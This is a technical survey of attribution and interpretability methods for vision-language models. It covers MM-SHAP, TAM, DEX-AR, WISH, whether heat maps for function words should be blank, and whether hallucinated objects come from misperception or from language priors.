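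Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, had earlier measured the contribution of each word and image patch separately. They hid random subsets of these tokens to estimate a Shapley value for each one, then summed the absolute values for the image and for the text. The image's share is its sum divided by the total. Researchers had previously measured reliance on the image by how much accuracy dropped without it, and had reached conflicting conclusions about whether models relied more on the image or the text. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that this drop is uninformative when the model is wrong even with the image, since it may have relied on the image and misread it.

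The text's share was largely independent of accuracy. On captions about the number of objects, one model's accuracy at preferring the true caption fell from 69% to 43% when the false captions used small numbers, which are common in training data. The text's share only fell from 47% to 46%. For the same model, the share depended much more on whether the caption matched the photograph. It was 36% when the caption matched and 63% when the caption came from a different photograph.

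MM-SHAP ignores whether a contribution is positive or negative. The four patch scores in the earlier example of cancellation (0.30, 0.12, −0.15 and −0.25) would therefore count as 0.82, although the photograph changed the probability by only 0.02. Ignoring the sign is sensible when testing whether a model uses its image at all, but it means that a high image share does not show that the image supported the word.

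In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) extended the method to models that write their answers token by token. In all four models they tested, the text contributed more than the image in every task, though the image contributed more to a model's explanations than to its answers. They rescaled the contributions separately for each output token before averaging, so a token that barely depended on either input counted as much as one that depended heavily on both.

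### What replaces the missing image

Researchers have tested models "without the image" in several ways. Parcalabescu and Frank's original method blacked out patches, Yuan and colleagues replaced the visual tokens with padding, and Shen and colleagues added so much noise that little of the picture remained. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six options on 100 yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs, using the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL.

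They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence again to measure how far the model's answers under each option differed from its answers to the text alone. Preventing the model from attending to the visual tokens gave the closest match, at 0.37. Replacing the tokens with padding or with an average token gave about 1.4. A black image gave 2.72, a blurred one 3.14 and a grey one 3.27. A plausible reason is that a grey rectangle is still a picture, and it clearly contains no tennis racket, so the model has visual grounds for answering "no".

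The choice also changed the score that Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues were developing, which measures how strongly an answer follows what the model would say from the text alone. The average score ranged from −0.33 to −0.61 across the six options, but the order of the questions, from most to least dependent on the text, stayed nearly the same. Rank correlations between attention masking and the other options were 0.95 to 0.99. This suggests that a dependence score can rank outputs fairly reliably if the researcher uses one baseline throughout. However, the evidence is limited to one model and 100 short answers, and captions could behave differently.

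### Direct and total dependence

Like most attribution methods, most of these scores hold the earlier words fixed, so they measure only a word's direct dependence on the image. Total dependence also includes indirect effects, as when the photograph leads the model to write "kitchen", which in turn makes "microwave" more likely.

The difference can be large. Suppose the model calls the room a kitchen in 90% of its captions with the photograph and 10% without it. After "kitchen", the probability that it mentions a microwave is 0.39 with the photograph and 0.34 without it, as before. After any other description, the probability is 0.02 either way. The overall probabilities are

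with the photograph: 0.90 × 0.39 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.353

without the photograph: 0.10 × 0.34 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.052

The logarithm of their ratio is 1.9, fourteen times the direct score of 0.137. The direct scores assign the remaining influence to "kitchen", which has a log ratio of 2.2. Someone who reads only the score for "microwave" would wrongly conclude that the photograph had little influence on that word.

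Shen and colleagues describe a model that called an unclear object in a photograph a "Nintendo Wii console". Only the first token, "N", and the last, "console", depended noticeably on the image. The tokens between them followed almost automatically from the text before them. If each token is scored separately, most of the name appears to come from the language prior, even though the image influenced the first token and, through it, the rest of the name. Adding up the log ratios over the whole name would avoid this mistake.

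The same issue affects scores over longer answers. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues propose plotting their score along a response, where a rising curve would show the model relying less on the picture and more on its language prior. They have not yet tested this, and with the earlier words held fixed, the curve could also rise because those words already state what the model found in the picture.

Some attribution methods remove the influence of earlier words from a word's map. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines the maps of the preceding tokens and subtracts the part of the current token's map that this combination can reproduce. Together with averaging over several versions of the image, this raised a measure of overlap with the named objects from 39.1 to 44.5 on one set of captions. The subtraction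 is useful for locating an object such as a kettle. But if the maps for "kitchen" and "microwave" both highlight the counter, that shared region may be a clue to how the model got from one word to the other, and subtracting it would hide the clue.

Total dependence is harder to measure because a researcher has to generate many captions with and without the photograph and count how many mention a microwave, allowing for different wordings. Without the photograph, the model may also write something other than a caption. The direct score is more practical to print beside each word, provided the label makes clear that the earlier words stayed fixed.

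### Dependence and truth

A word can depend strongly on the image and still be false, as when LLaVA-1.5 called a surfboard a snowboard. Chen and colleagues used EAGLE to find the image regions that led to other such errors. Conversely, a model that calls a banana yellow because bananas usually are, rather than because of the image, will often be right.

Ye and colleagues nevertheless found that, on average, correctly named objects in captions had higher scores for dependence on the image than hallucinated ones. Shen and colleagues' results show why this average is a weak guide to any particular word. In captions that a version of LLaVA-1.5 wrote for 500 photographs, the image barely affected most of the real objects named and most of the hallucinated ones. About 95% of hallucinations also occurred within three tokens of a barely affected token, but the same would probably be true of the real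 objects, since most tokens in the captions were barely affected.

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues report a much stronger link between following the language prior and answering wrongly. They scored answers from nine models by how closely they followed the prior, then divided the answers into ten groups by score. Accuracy fell from 96% in the lowest group to 15% in the highest. However, the benchmark's pictures contradict common sense, so an answer based on the text alone is usually wrong. For one model on two sets of ordinary photographs, the score separated wrong answers from right ones with an accuracy measure of 0.63 and 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers also shrank most images to at most 160 pixels on the longer side, which may have made the models rely on the text more than usual.

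Training a model to depend more on the image does not reliably make it more truthful either. Shen and colleagues gave extra weight during training to tokens that the image made more likely. In all five of their set-ups, the models named more of the objects that were present, but the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object rose in two set-ups and fell in three.

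## Articles and prepositions: should their maps be empty?

Five of the eight words in "A kitchen with a kettle and a microwave" refer to nothing visible. Linguists call words such as "a", "with" and "and" function words, because their role is mainly grammatical. Researchers disagree about what an attribution map should show for them. Some treat a blank map as correct and penalize a method for any other result. Others report that the map for the "a" before "kettle" tends to highlight the kettle, one step before the model outputs the word "kettle".

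### The visual sentinel

The question is older than current vision-language models. Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Knowing When to Look*, pointed out that most captioning models of the time attended to the image for every word, whether or not the word needed it. They built a model with an alternative, the visual sentinel, which is a vector that summarises what the model already holds in memory. At each step, the model divided its attention between the sentinel and a 7-by-7 grid of image regions. If β is the sentinel's share, the model predicted the next word partly from the mixture

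β × sentinel + (1 − β) × attended image regions

The model learned to set β from captions alone, without labels for parts of speech. Lu and colleagues used 1 − β to measure how much each word drew on the image. This value was above 0.9 for words such as "red" and "snowboard" in their examples, and low for "the", "of" and "to". In a version without the sentinel, the attention map for "of" spread around the borders of the image, probably because the model had to place the weights somewhere in the image.

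The values did not cleanly separate visual words from grammatical ones. "A" usually scored high at the start of a caption, where the model needs the image to choose between singular and plural, and much lower in "on a table". "Phone" names a visible object but scored fairly low because it so often follows "cell". Rankings of the same words by their scores on two photograph collections had a correlation of only 0.483. A rule that every article should have an empty map would therefore have been wrong even for this early model.

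The model received a summary of the whole photograph at every step, so its memory, and therefore the sentinel, already contained visual information. A word with a low score could still depend on the image, because the score measures only whether the model drew on particular regions again for that word.

### TAM and the case for blank maps

Current vision-language models have no sentinel, so an attribution method has to infer which words needed the image. TAM, the method from *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, first scores the word at each image patch, much as the logit lens does. It then estimates the interference by averaging the maps of all earlier tokens, including those in the prompt, with more weight on tokens closely related to the current word. TAM scales this estimate to fit the word's own map as closely as possible, subtracts it from that map, filters out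 isolated bright spots and sets negative values to zero.

Suppose the four patches of the kitchen photograph score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 for "with", and the interference estimate is 1.0, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The best scaling factor is 1.99, and subtracting the scaled estimate leaves about 0.01, 0.00, 0.10 and 0. Rescaling these values alone would bring the third patch to full brightness. TAM avoids this by rescaling the image scores together with its scores for the earlier text, so a map that is faint compared with the text stays faint.

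The paper also introduces a metric for function words. It takes a brightness threshold from the maps for the nouns in the same caption, then measures how much of the function word's map lies below it. A blank map scores 100%. In captions from a small Qwen2-VL model, the subtraction step raised the score from 52% to 69%. An older attention-based method scored 99.5%, but only because it left almost everything blank, including the objects. The paper therefore combines this metric with a measure of overlap for object words.

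The TAM paper acknowledges that its metrics measure plausibility (whether a map looks right to a person), not faithfulness. It argues that faithfulness tests are invalid for these models because covering part of the image changes the text the model writes. This objection is weaker than it seems, because a researcher can keep the original caption fixed and measure how probable each of its words remains, as DEX-AR and WISH do to test their maps.

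The metric also leaves out prepositions and numerals, on the grounds that they concern location and quantity. This exception is sensible, since "on" can describe a visible relation. But it excludes "with", the paper's own example of a word whose map was too bright.

### How DEX-AR discounts words driven by text

DEX-AR compares gradients instead of subtracting maps. For each attention head, it finds the image token and the text token to which the word's score is most sensitive, then subtracts the text token's gradient from the image token's. The head's weight is this difference, or zero if the text gradient is larger. Bousselham and colleagues use the strongest gradient rather than the average so that a small object, such as a tennis ball, is not at a disadvantage against a large one, such as the sky.

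DEX-AR uses a similar comparison to give each word a weight. It subtracts the strongest text gradient in any head from the strongest image gradient in any head. If the image and text gradients are 0.8 and 0.3 for "kettle", the word gets a weight of 0.5. If they are 0.2 and 0.6 for "with", the difference is negative and the word gets a weight of zero. The map for the whole sentence is the weighted sum of the word maps, so "with" contributes nothing.

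To test this, the researchers built a dataset called PascalVOC-QA from photographs with outlined objects. Each answer joins object names with preset phrases, as in "I see a dog as well as a chair", so the researchers know in advance which words are filler. For LLaVA-1.5, they divided the explanation's strength on the other words by its strength on the filler. This ratio rose from 9.16 without either set of weights to 96.12 with both. Most of the gain came from the word weights. The ratio was 89.29 with the word weights alone and 16.84 with the head weights alone.

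The gradient comparison separates object names from stock phrases very well, but this result does not show that the image had no influence on the stock phrases, because the dataset's labels assume that it had none. Phrases such as "as well as" are unusually predictable, and the researchers chose them rather than taking them from the model's output. A harder test would use function words from the model's own captions, since some of those words may depend on the picture.

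The word weights also affect only the map for the whole sentence, so the separate map for "with" will normally still have a fully bright patch even if the word's weight is zero.

### How WISH builds a map

WISH (November 2026) comes partly from the same group, and Bousselham worked on both methods, but it led to a different view of function words. To estimate the effect of blocking a head's view of the image, it gives each image token a contribution:

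contribution = attention weight × (token's gradient − head's average gradient)

The average is weighted by attention and covers all the tokens the head can read. It matters because blocking one token makes the head attend more to the others. WISH adds up the positive contributions and divides the sum by the share of attention that would remain after blocking the tokens they come from.

For example, suppose a head gives the kettle's patch a weight of 0.20, another patch 0.10 and the text 0.70, and the gradients are 3.0, −1.0 and 0. The average gradient is 0.20 × 3.0 − 0.10 × 1.0 = 0.5. The kettle's patch contributes 0.20 × (3.0 − 0.5) = 0.5. The other patch's contribution is negative, so WISH ignores it. The head's score is 0.5 / (1 − 0.20) = 0.625.

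WISH then ranks all the heads and plots their scores from highest to lowest. The curve usually drops steeply before flattening into a long tail. To find the bend, WISH draws a straight line from the first point to the last and cuts the list where the curve is farthest below the line. On one set of photographs, this kept an average of 59 to 71 heads per word, depending on the model. WISH smooths each remaining head's map of positive gradients, combines the maps with a median that favours the higher-ranked heads, and rescales the result.

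These estimates closely match what happens when researchers block the heads one at a time, with a median rank correlation above 0.999 across six models. However, both describe the word's score at the head's own layer, which WISH computes with the logit lens. They do not directly measure the effect on the word the model finally writes.

WISH also has no step for determining that a word did not need the image. Every word that Wahba and colleagues explained had at least 897 heads with a positive score, out of 1,024 to 1,280. The cutoff depends only on the shape of the curve, so dividing every score by thirty would leave the same heads selected. The final rescaling then hides that difference in size.

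### The map for "a" and the noun that follows

In one caption, a model describes a woman in a green vest leading a horse. The WISH map for the opening "A" highlights the woman, and the map for the later "a" highlights the horse. Wahba and colleagues call this look-ahead grounding. It is plausible because English speakers cannot choose between "a" and "an" without knowing the next word, or between "a" and "two" without knowing how many things they are about to name. Earlier studies of text-only models also found information about later words in a model's internal state.

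The researchers introduced two metrics to test whether the pattern is general. One, function-word perturbation, measures how far the log-probability of the coming noun falls when the region that the map for "a" marks brightest is covered, minus the average fall when the regions marked for the caption's other function words are covered. If the log-probability of "horse" falls by 1.4 when the region for its own article is covered and by 0.6 when the region for the woman's article is covered, the score is 0.8. A method that draws the same map for every word scores zero. The final score is an average over covered areas from none to 90% of the image.

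Function-word segmentation compares the map with outlines people drew around the objects. It measures the map's overlap with the object about to be named and subtracts its average overlap with the other objects the caption introduces. Both metrics measure whether the map picks out the right object, without relying on anyone's opinion about whether "a" should have a map.

The test covered 2,984 nouns in captions from six models, including LLaVA-1.5 and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. Each noun had to name an object outlined in the photograph, follow its function word and be the first mention of that kind of object. The table gives averages over the six models, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column shows how far the function word's own log-probability fell when the researchers covered the region marked for it.

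| Method | Function-word perturbation | Function-word segmentation (percentage points) | Fall in the function word itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| WISH | 0.52 (0.41 to 0.62) | 2.68 (2.10 to 3.24) | 1.57 (1.46 to 1.69) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.35 (0.30 to 0.40) | 0.88 (0.67 to 1.10) | 1.36 (1.26 to 1.47) |
| Attention weights | 0.34 (0.28 to 0.40) | 0.70 (0.48 to 0.95) | 1.24 (1.16 to 1.32) |
| TAM | 0.16 (0.06 to 0.26) | 1.05 (0.43 to 1.68) | 1.03 (0.93 to 1.12) |
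| DEX-AR | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.20) | 0.77 (0.25 to 1.26) | 1.32 (1.23 to 1.42) |

A perturbation score of 0.52 means that covering the region marked for a noun's own function word made the noun about 40% less probable than covering a region marked for another function word did. The segmentation score is small compared with the average overlap of 22 points between WISH's maps for object words and the objects, so the maps for function words only slightly favour the object about to be named.

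The strongest evidence in the table is that every method has positive scores with intervals above zero. Plain attention maps include every head and use no gradients, so WISH's choice of heads cannot explain their result. Rescaling cannot explain the perturbation scores either, because they depend only on the order of the patches. Even TAM, which is designed to weaken the maps for these words, scored 3.08 for segmentation on the newest LLaVA model, the highest of any method. On two older models, however, its scores on both metrics were slightly negative.

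WISH and TAM also measure partly different words. WISH's figures give equal weight to determiners (such as "a" and "the"), prepositions, conjunctions and numerals, so half the weight goes to the two categories that TAM's metric leaves out. Few people would be surprised that a map for "three" marks three children, or want that map to be blank. The average is therefore weaker evidence about "a" than the article examples suggest.

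### Tests that could separate the two views

Look-ahead grounding and the argument for blank maps could both be right, because the first is about where a map is bright and the second is mostly about how much the image mattered. Suppose that after "A kitchen with", the word "a" has a probability of 0.70 with the photograph and 0.63 without it. Its log ratio is 0.11, compared with 4.1 for "kettle". The photograph's small influence on "a" may come entirely from the kettle. On a scale shared with "kettle", the right map for "a" would then be almost blank, with a faint mark on the kettle.

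The last column of the table suggests that the influence is sometimes larger, since a fall of 1.57 makes a function word roughly five times less probable. But the average includes numerals, and the researchers covered as much as 90% of the image with a flat colour, which may itself lead the model towards a different sentence. In this column, a blank map counts as covering nothing, so each of TAM's blank maps is recorded as a fall of zero. The same map gets the maximum score on TAM's own metric. Neither score depends on whether the blank map was correct.

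A better control would apply the function-word perturbation comparison to the function word itself. The researchers could cover the region marked for "a", then regions marked for other function words, then random regions of the same size, and measure the probability of "a" after each. If only covering the region for "a" lowers that probability substantially, a blank map would hide the model's use of the image. If covering any of the regions has about the same effect, the bright patch on the kettle does little to explain why the model wrote "a".

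Blocking attention heads would avoid the flat patches. When Wahba and colleagues stopped all of WISH's selected heads from reading the image, the log of an object word's final probability fell by 0.21 to 0.88 on one set of photographs and by 0.53 to 1.75 on another. Blocking the same number of random heads changed it by at most 0.04. The same experiment on articles would be especially useful because WISH ranks heads by their effect at their own layer, so a head could rank highly for "a" and still have almost no effect on whether the model writes it.

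It is also possible that the model uses the kettle region of the image at this step only to prepare for the next one. Blocking the image while the model produces "a" would then leave "a" just as probable but make "kettle" less probable one step later. A blank map would correctly show that the image did not affect the article, but it would miss the model's preparation for the next word. A single map cannot show this difference unless its label states which word's probability the scores refer to.

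### When the coming noun is hallucinated

The WISH test used only nouns that named an outlined object, so its results do not cover the "a" before "microwave" when the photograph has no microwave. The researchers do show a few maps for nouns that name absent objects. LLaVA-1.5 described a pie tin with a knife in it, and the WISH map for "knife" fell on a pair of scissors. If the map for the preceding "a" also fell on the scissors, the mistake would probably have begun before the model wrote the noun. But nobody has tested whether articles before hallucinated nouns follow this pattern.

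When the model writes "a microwave", the map for "a" could highlight the counter, because the counter makes a microwave likely, or a toaster that the model came close to naming. The model has not yet selected the noun when it writes "a", and several may still be likely. Wahba and colleagues always took the most probable token, which makes the article and the noun more likely to concern the same object. Many systems instead pick tokens partly at random, so the model could write "a" based on the toaster and then produce "microwave". Someone who saw the toaster highlighted in the map for "a" might wrongly conclude that the model had mistaken it for a microwave.

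Function-word perturbation can be calculated for a hallucinated noun because it needs only the maps and the noun's probability, but function-word segmentation cannot, since there is no object to outline. A positive perturbation score for "microwave" would show that the region marked for its article helped produce the false word. A score near zero would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that the model relied on the text, or that the article's map marked an object missing from the caption. Generating several captions from the same opening, "A kitchen with a kettle and a", would help distinguish these explanations, since an object that almost appeared in the original caption should appear in some of the others.

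## Objects that are not in the picture

When a model names an object that is not in the photograph, it may have mistaken something in the bright region of the heat map for that object, which is a misperception. The hallucination may instead be prior-driven, meaning that the preceding text and the model's training made the word likely regardless of what the bright region contained. The heat maps for these two errors can look alike, and researchers disagree about how common each error is.

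### The case for too little attention

A common explanation of hallucinated objects is that the model attends too little to the image and relies on its language prior instead. Many proposed remedies therefore strengthen the model's attention to visual tokens. If the explanation is right, the model should attend noticeably less to the image when it names a hallucinated object than when it names one that is in the picture.

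In 2025, Jiang, Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a detector called SVAR, which adds up the image's share of attention over the model's middle layers. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Beyond the Global Scores* on captions of photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector ranks a random hallucinated word as more suspicious than a random real one, so 0.5 is chance. SVAR scored 0.75 on LLaVA-1.5, 0.68 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.87 on InternVL-2.5. In a separate comparison in the same paper, it scored between 0.85 and 0.88 on all three, so the figures evidently depend on the set-up.

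The amount of attention therefore carries some information about hallucination. But Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network on SVAR's attention figures, and such a network can use the difference whether hallucinated words come with more attention or less. Its success does not prove that hallucinated words came with less attention to the image, or that low attention caused them. On yes-or-no questions about objects, the same detector scored 0.37, worse than guessing.

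More direct evidence, from an intervention, does not support the simple version of the explanation. In *Two Causes, Not One*, Si, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked a model whether particular objects were in a photograph. When they increased attention to the regions already weighted most by attention heads that reliably locate named objects, the model answered "yes" more often, whether or not the object was there. Increasing attention to the remaining regions made it answer "no" more often. More attention to the image can therefore produce more hallucinated objects or fewer, depending on which regions receive it.

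### Equal attention for real and absent objects

In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared how a model divides its attention between image and text when it names real and hallucinated objects. They had the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 randomly chosen COCO photographs, then used a standard tool to sort the objects in its captions into real and hallucinated. They recorded the division of attention for each word in all 32 layers.

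For object words, the model's attention went through four stages. It attended strongly to both image and text in the first two layers, mostly to text in layers 3 to 19, and mostly to the image in layers 20 to 27. Text's share of attention rose again in the last five layers. For other words, the model attended little to the image after the first two layers. In the layers where the image dominated, the researchers found no systematic difference between real and hallucinated objects. The supplement to *Same Attention, Different Truths* reports the same result for a larger LLaVA-1.5, for Shikra and for Qwen2-VL, although the layers where the image dominates vary by model.

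This result is hard to reconcile with SVAR's success. One possible explanation is that SVAR uses layers 5 to 18, which come before the stage that Wang and colleagues compared. However, they describe the attention curves for real and hallucinated objects in their supplement as very similar across the whole model. Another possible explanation is that a trained detector can find a usable pattern across layers even when the two groups have similar averages. The finding still rules out a large general shortage of attention in these four models.

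Putting heat maps on a shared scale does not always stop them from being misleading. If the scores are attention weights from layers 20 to 27, those for "microwave" will on average be about as large as those for "kettle", so the two maps will be about equally bright.

### What the attended patches decode to

Wang and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the image tokens that received the most attention. When the model wrote "suitcase" for a real suitcase, the attended patches decoded to "suit" and "lug", the beginnings of "suitcase" and "luggage". When it hallucinated a cell phone, it attended to a blurry patch of ground that did not decode to anything like a phone.

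They built a consistency check on this difference. For each object word, the check takes the three most attended image tokens and converts each into its most likely word. If none of the three is close enough in meaning to the word in the caption, the check flags the object as hallucinated. On LLaVA-1.5, 79% of the flagged words were hallucinations, and the check caught 80% of all hallucinations. With only one token, it caught 85% but wrongly flagged many more words, so only 59% of flagged words were hallucinations. The check was also weaker on Qwen2-VL, where the logit lens produced meaningful words only in the last layer or two. The check may therefore flag an object simply because the logit lens could not decode the patch.

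The check can also fail in the other direction, because it compares the caption with the model's internal reading of the patch, and that reading may be wrong too. *EAZY* (Che, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a photograph of a fruit stand for which LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated apples and oranges. At three patches on a papaya, the logit lens gave "apple" and "orange", so the internal reading agreed with the false caption.

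This example seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' claim that the regions behind hallucinated objects do not decode to those objects. This may be partly because Che and colleagues looked at the five most likely words for each patch, whereas the consistency check uses only the first. The 20% of hallucinations that the check missed may also include cases like the papaya. If so, the check would be least reliable for the most complete misperceptions, in which the patch itself decodes to the false word.

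### Removing the attended patches

Wang and colleagues tested whether the attended region caused the word by covering the region and having the model write a new caption. If the hallucinated object disappeared from the caption, they classified the error as visual uncertainty, which is close to misperception as used here. If it remained, they attributed the error to a contextual prior. Visual uncertainty was about twice as common.

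The regions in the first group were often blurred or ambiguous. A round, ceramic-looking area led to "bowl", and folds in clothing led to "handbag". In the second group, the model still mentioned a microwave in a kitchen and a chair in a hotel bedroom after the researchers covered the regions it had attended to. Those regions had decoded correctly to "vent" and "lamp".

Che and colleagues ran a similar test on 200 photographs chosen because LLaVA-1.5 consistently hallucinated objects in them. For each hallucinated object, they zeroed out the five image tokens that received the most attention. Of the 284 hallucinated objects, 74% disappeared from the new captions. For the fruit stand, removing just the three papaya tokens made the apples and oranges disappear, and the new caption mentioned the kiwis that were actually there.

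When the researchers removed eight tokens per object, about 80% of hallucinated objects disappeared but only about 10% of real ones. The real objects that were lost tended to be small or at the edge of the picture. One was a microwave only partly in view. Its name takes three text tokens, each with its own list of attended patches, so the method removed more of the image than usual.

The contrast suggests that hallucinated objects usually depend on a few patches, while more patches support real ones. But both studies let the model write a new caption, and a word can disappear because the caption changes before the point where the word appeared. In the handbag example, the original caption mentioned one parked car and then the handbag, but the new one ended after mentioning two parked cars. Removing the same number of randomly chosen patches would show how many hallucinations disappear after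 any small disturbance.

### Why attention moves elsewhere

When Wang and colleagues covered the attended region and the microwave remained in the caption, the model attended to a different region instead. They attribute this to a learned routine in which the model attends to some part of the image before it names an object, even when the context has already determined which object it will name. In that case, the region it attends to has little effect on the word.

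The constraint that attention weights sum to one cannot explain this alone, because a head could put all its weight on the text. The explanation also requires a learned tendency to attend to the picture when naming objects. This is plausible because the objects named in training captions are usually in the picture, and attending to them helps to predict their names.

Wang and colleagues devised a correction that gives some support to this account. When a hallucination survived masking, they replaced the model's scores for the next word with the logit lens scores for the most attended patch. In one kitchen caption, this changed "microwave" to "ventilation system". The share of captions with at least one hallucinated object fell from 49.8% to 34.2% with masking alone, and to 26.8% with both corrections. Complete replacement worked better than the mixtures they tried, which suggests that the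 attended patches contained useful information that the model had not used. However, the method is crude. In another caption, it changed two benches to "two Hinweis signs", putting a German word for "notice" in an English sentence.

Attention may also shift because an oven, a refrigerator and a counter each make "microwave" more likely, so when one is covered, the others still support the word. In that case, attention to the second region would affect the prediction. To separate the two explanations, researchers could keep the earlier words fixed and block attention to the whole image at the step that produces "microwave". If the word stayed just as probable, attention to the image at that step had no effect on it.

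### Strong attention and scattered attention

Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *When Looking Is Not Enough*, tracked a model's preferred answer from layer to layer. In one example, they asked LLaVA-1.5 whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body. The correct answer was "no", but the model answered "yes" with a probability of 0.58. "Yes" overtook "no" in the intermediate layers, while attention to the image was still high. That attention then peaked at the layer that produced the wrong answer.

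They also examined a larger set of questions that the model had answered wrongly. The layer with the most attention to the image favoured the correct answer in only 7.7% of cases. A low figure is expected when every final answer is wrong, but the layer where attention varied least between neighbouring patches favoured the correct answer in 43% of cases. So in many of these errors the model came close to the right answer at some layer, and the amount of attention to the image was a poor guide to which layer.

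Nguyen and colleagues looked at how attention was spread over the picture. Using 4,000 COCO photographs and three models, they found that attention formed compact clusters for real objects and was weaker and more scattered for hallucinated ones. Many weak links to unrelated patches can add up to a large total, which is why they consider totals such as SVAR's unreliable. To measure the spread, they keep the top 10% of patches, join the neighbouring ones into groups, and discard small groups as probable attention sinks. The score is

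dispersion = (1 − m) × H

where m is the attention that falls on the remaining groups, and H measures how evenly attention is spread over the patches outside the top 10%, from 0 for a single patch to 1 for a uniform spread. A simple classifier that used this score from every layer reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.73 to 0.77. A second measure, the similarity between the word's internal state and the best-matching patches, did slightly better. With both measures and a more flexible classifier, the F1 score rose to between 0.82 and 0.90.

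The dispersion score may measure how much attention the image receives as well as how widely that attention is spread. Suppose the image receives 40% of a word's attention, three quarters of it in compact groups, and H is 0.9. Then m is 0.30 and the score is 0.63. If the image receives only 4% of another word's attention, distributed in the same way, m is 0.03 and the score is 0.87. The second word gets a higher score although its attention map has the same shape. Rescaling the weights to sum to one over the image before calculating m would avoid this.

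Wang and colleagues, by contrast, show hallucinated objects with attention focused on particular regions. However, they measured total attention and illustrated the focus only with examples, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. Che and colleagues saw both patterns. Attention for hallucinated apples was spread over papayas and kiwis, while attention for a hallucinated television concentrated on a microwave, which has a similar glass panel and frame. If misperceptions tend to produce focused attention maps and prior-driven hallucinations scattered ones, hallucinated objects would look more scattered on average even though many of their maps were sharply focused. Nobody has yet sorted hallucinations by cause and compared their maps.

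### Tracing the circuits

Attention shows only how information moves between tokens. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues, 2026) also examines the calculations within each layer, using a transcoder trained for every layer of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. A transcoder is a simplified stand-in for one component of a layer. Each one here has 40,960 features, but only 64 are active at a time, so researchers can trace a circuit from image patches through the active features to a word.

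The circuits behind 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers differed only slightly. The traced paths covered an average of 64 token positions in hallucinated answers and 70 in correct ones. The most active feature accounted for 5.3% of total activation in hallucinated answers and 5.0% in correct ones. A classifier that used five such measurements had an AUC of 0.68. The shorter paths may reflect a greater reliance on recent text, but this is only a guess because the measurement does not separate image tokens from text tokens. Circuit tracing cannot yet reliably distinguish hallucinated answers from correct ones.

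As a control, the researchers in the same study paired questions such as "What is the capital of France?" with unrelated photographs. Their method still produced a heat map of the highest-scoring patches, but removing those patches barely changed the probability of the answer. The same test would be easy to run on "microwave". If covering the brightest region has no effect on the word while the earlier text stays fixed, the map does not show what caused it.

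### How many hallucinations start in the image?

Using a masking test, Wang and colleagues attribute about two thirds of hallucinations to the image and one third to contextual priors. Che and colleagues attribute 80% to what they call visual bias, 8.6% to language priors and 11.4% to other factors. Nguyen and colleagues give no percentages but conclude that priors are the main cause, because hallucinated words match no part of the image well.

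Much of the disagreement comes from the tests. Che and colleagues did not derive their percentages from the removal of tokens alone. They first added noise until little of each picture was recognisable. A fifth of the hallucinated objects still appeared in the captions, and the researchers counted the other 80% as caused by the image. Of the fifth that remained, 43% also survived the removal of the most attended tokens, and only these counted as prior-driven:

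0.20 × 0.43 = 0.086, or 8.6%

But removing the tokens from the original photographs left 26% of hallucinated objects in place. This is much closer to Wang and colleagues' one third, and both figures come from the same model family and similar tests. The 8.6% figure is low mainly because it counts only objects that survived two tests.

The kitchen caption shows why noise and masking can give opposite results. Heavy noise hides the vent along with the kettle, the counter and everything else that identifies the room. The model would probably no longer write "kitchen", so the microwave would disappear from the caption and count as a visual error. Masking covers only a few patches and leaves the kitchen recognisable, so the microwave would remain and count as prior-driven. Both results make sense if the photograph made the microwave likely mainly by leading the model to write "kitchen". The noise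 test comes closer to measuring total dependence on the image, while the masking test measures dependence on one small region.

A learned association can also act through a particular region of the image. Si and colleagues asked a model whether there was a sink in a photograph that showed a toilet but no sink. The model answered "yes", and its attention suggested that it had treated part of the toilet as evidence of a sink. They attribute this to how often the two appear together in training images. Covering the toilet would probably change the answer, so a masking test would classify the error as visual even though it came from a statistical association. Resemblance may also have contributed, since both objects are often white ceramic bowls.

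Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion is weaker evidence about how common each kind of hallucination is. We would expect a hallucinated word to match every patch poorly whether it came from a prior or the model had guessed from a blurred shape. Their measures distinguish hallucinated objects from real ones, but they don't distinguish between kinds of hallucination.

Both sets of percentages also come from LLaVA-1.5, an old and relatively weak model. In Wang and colleagues' tests, 50% of its captions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 31% for Qwen2-VL. A model with better vision may misperceive fewer objects, so prior-driven errors would make up a larger share of its errors even if their number stayed the same.

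### Working backwards from a known error

Chen and colleagues used their search method, EAGLE, to find the regions behind individual wrong answers to RePOPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. The surfboard that LLaVA-1.5 mistook for a snowboard comes from this experiment. For each answer, the researchers explained the first token the model should have written. Because the model had wrongly answered "yes", they searched for the regions that most affected "no". They then removed regions one at a time until the model's answer became correct.

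In another example, a model from the InternVL family failed to find a spoon that lay partly behind a fork, but recognised it when the researchers removed the head of the fork. Because the model missed an object instead of inventing one, the responsible region on the map contained something that interfered with recognising the spoon, not the spoon itself or anything mistaken for it. Si and colleagues describe a different kind of miss, in which the attention heads that locate objects attended to the correct region but the model still answered "no". A map from those heads would mark the spoon even though the model denied there was one.

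EAGLE often corrected an error by removing only a small part of the image. With a limit of 10% of the regions, it corrected slightly more than twice as many errors as the best competing method on each of three models. This is good evidence that many wrong answers depend on small parts of the image. However, the removed part may not always be what misled the model. With only two possible answers, any disturbance that changes a wrong answer also corrects it, and the search chooses regions for their effect on the correct answer.

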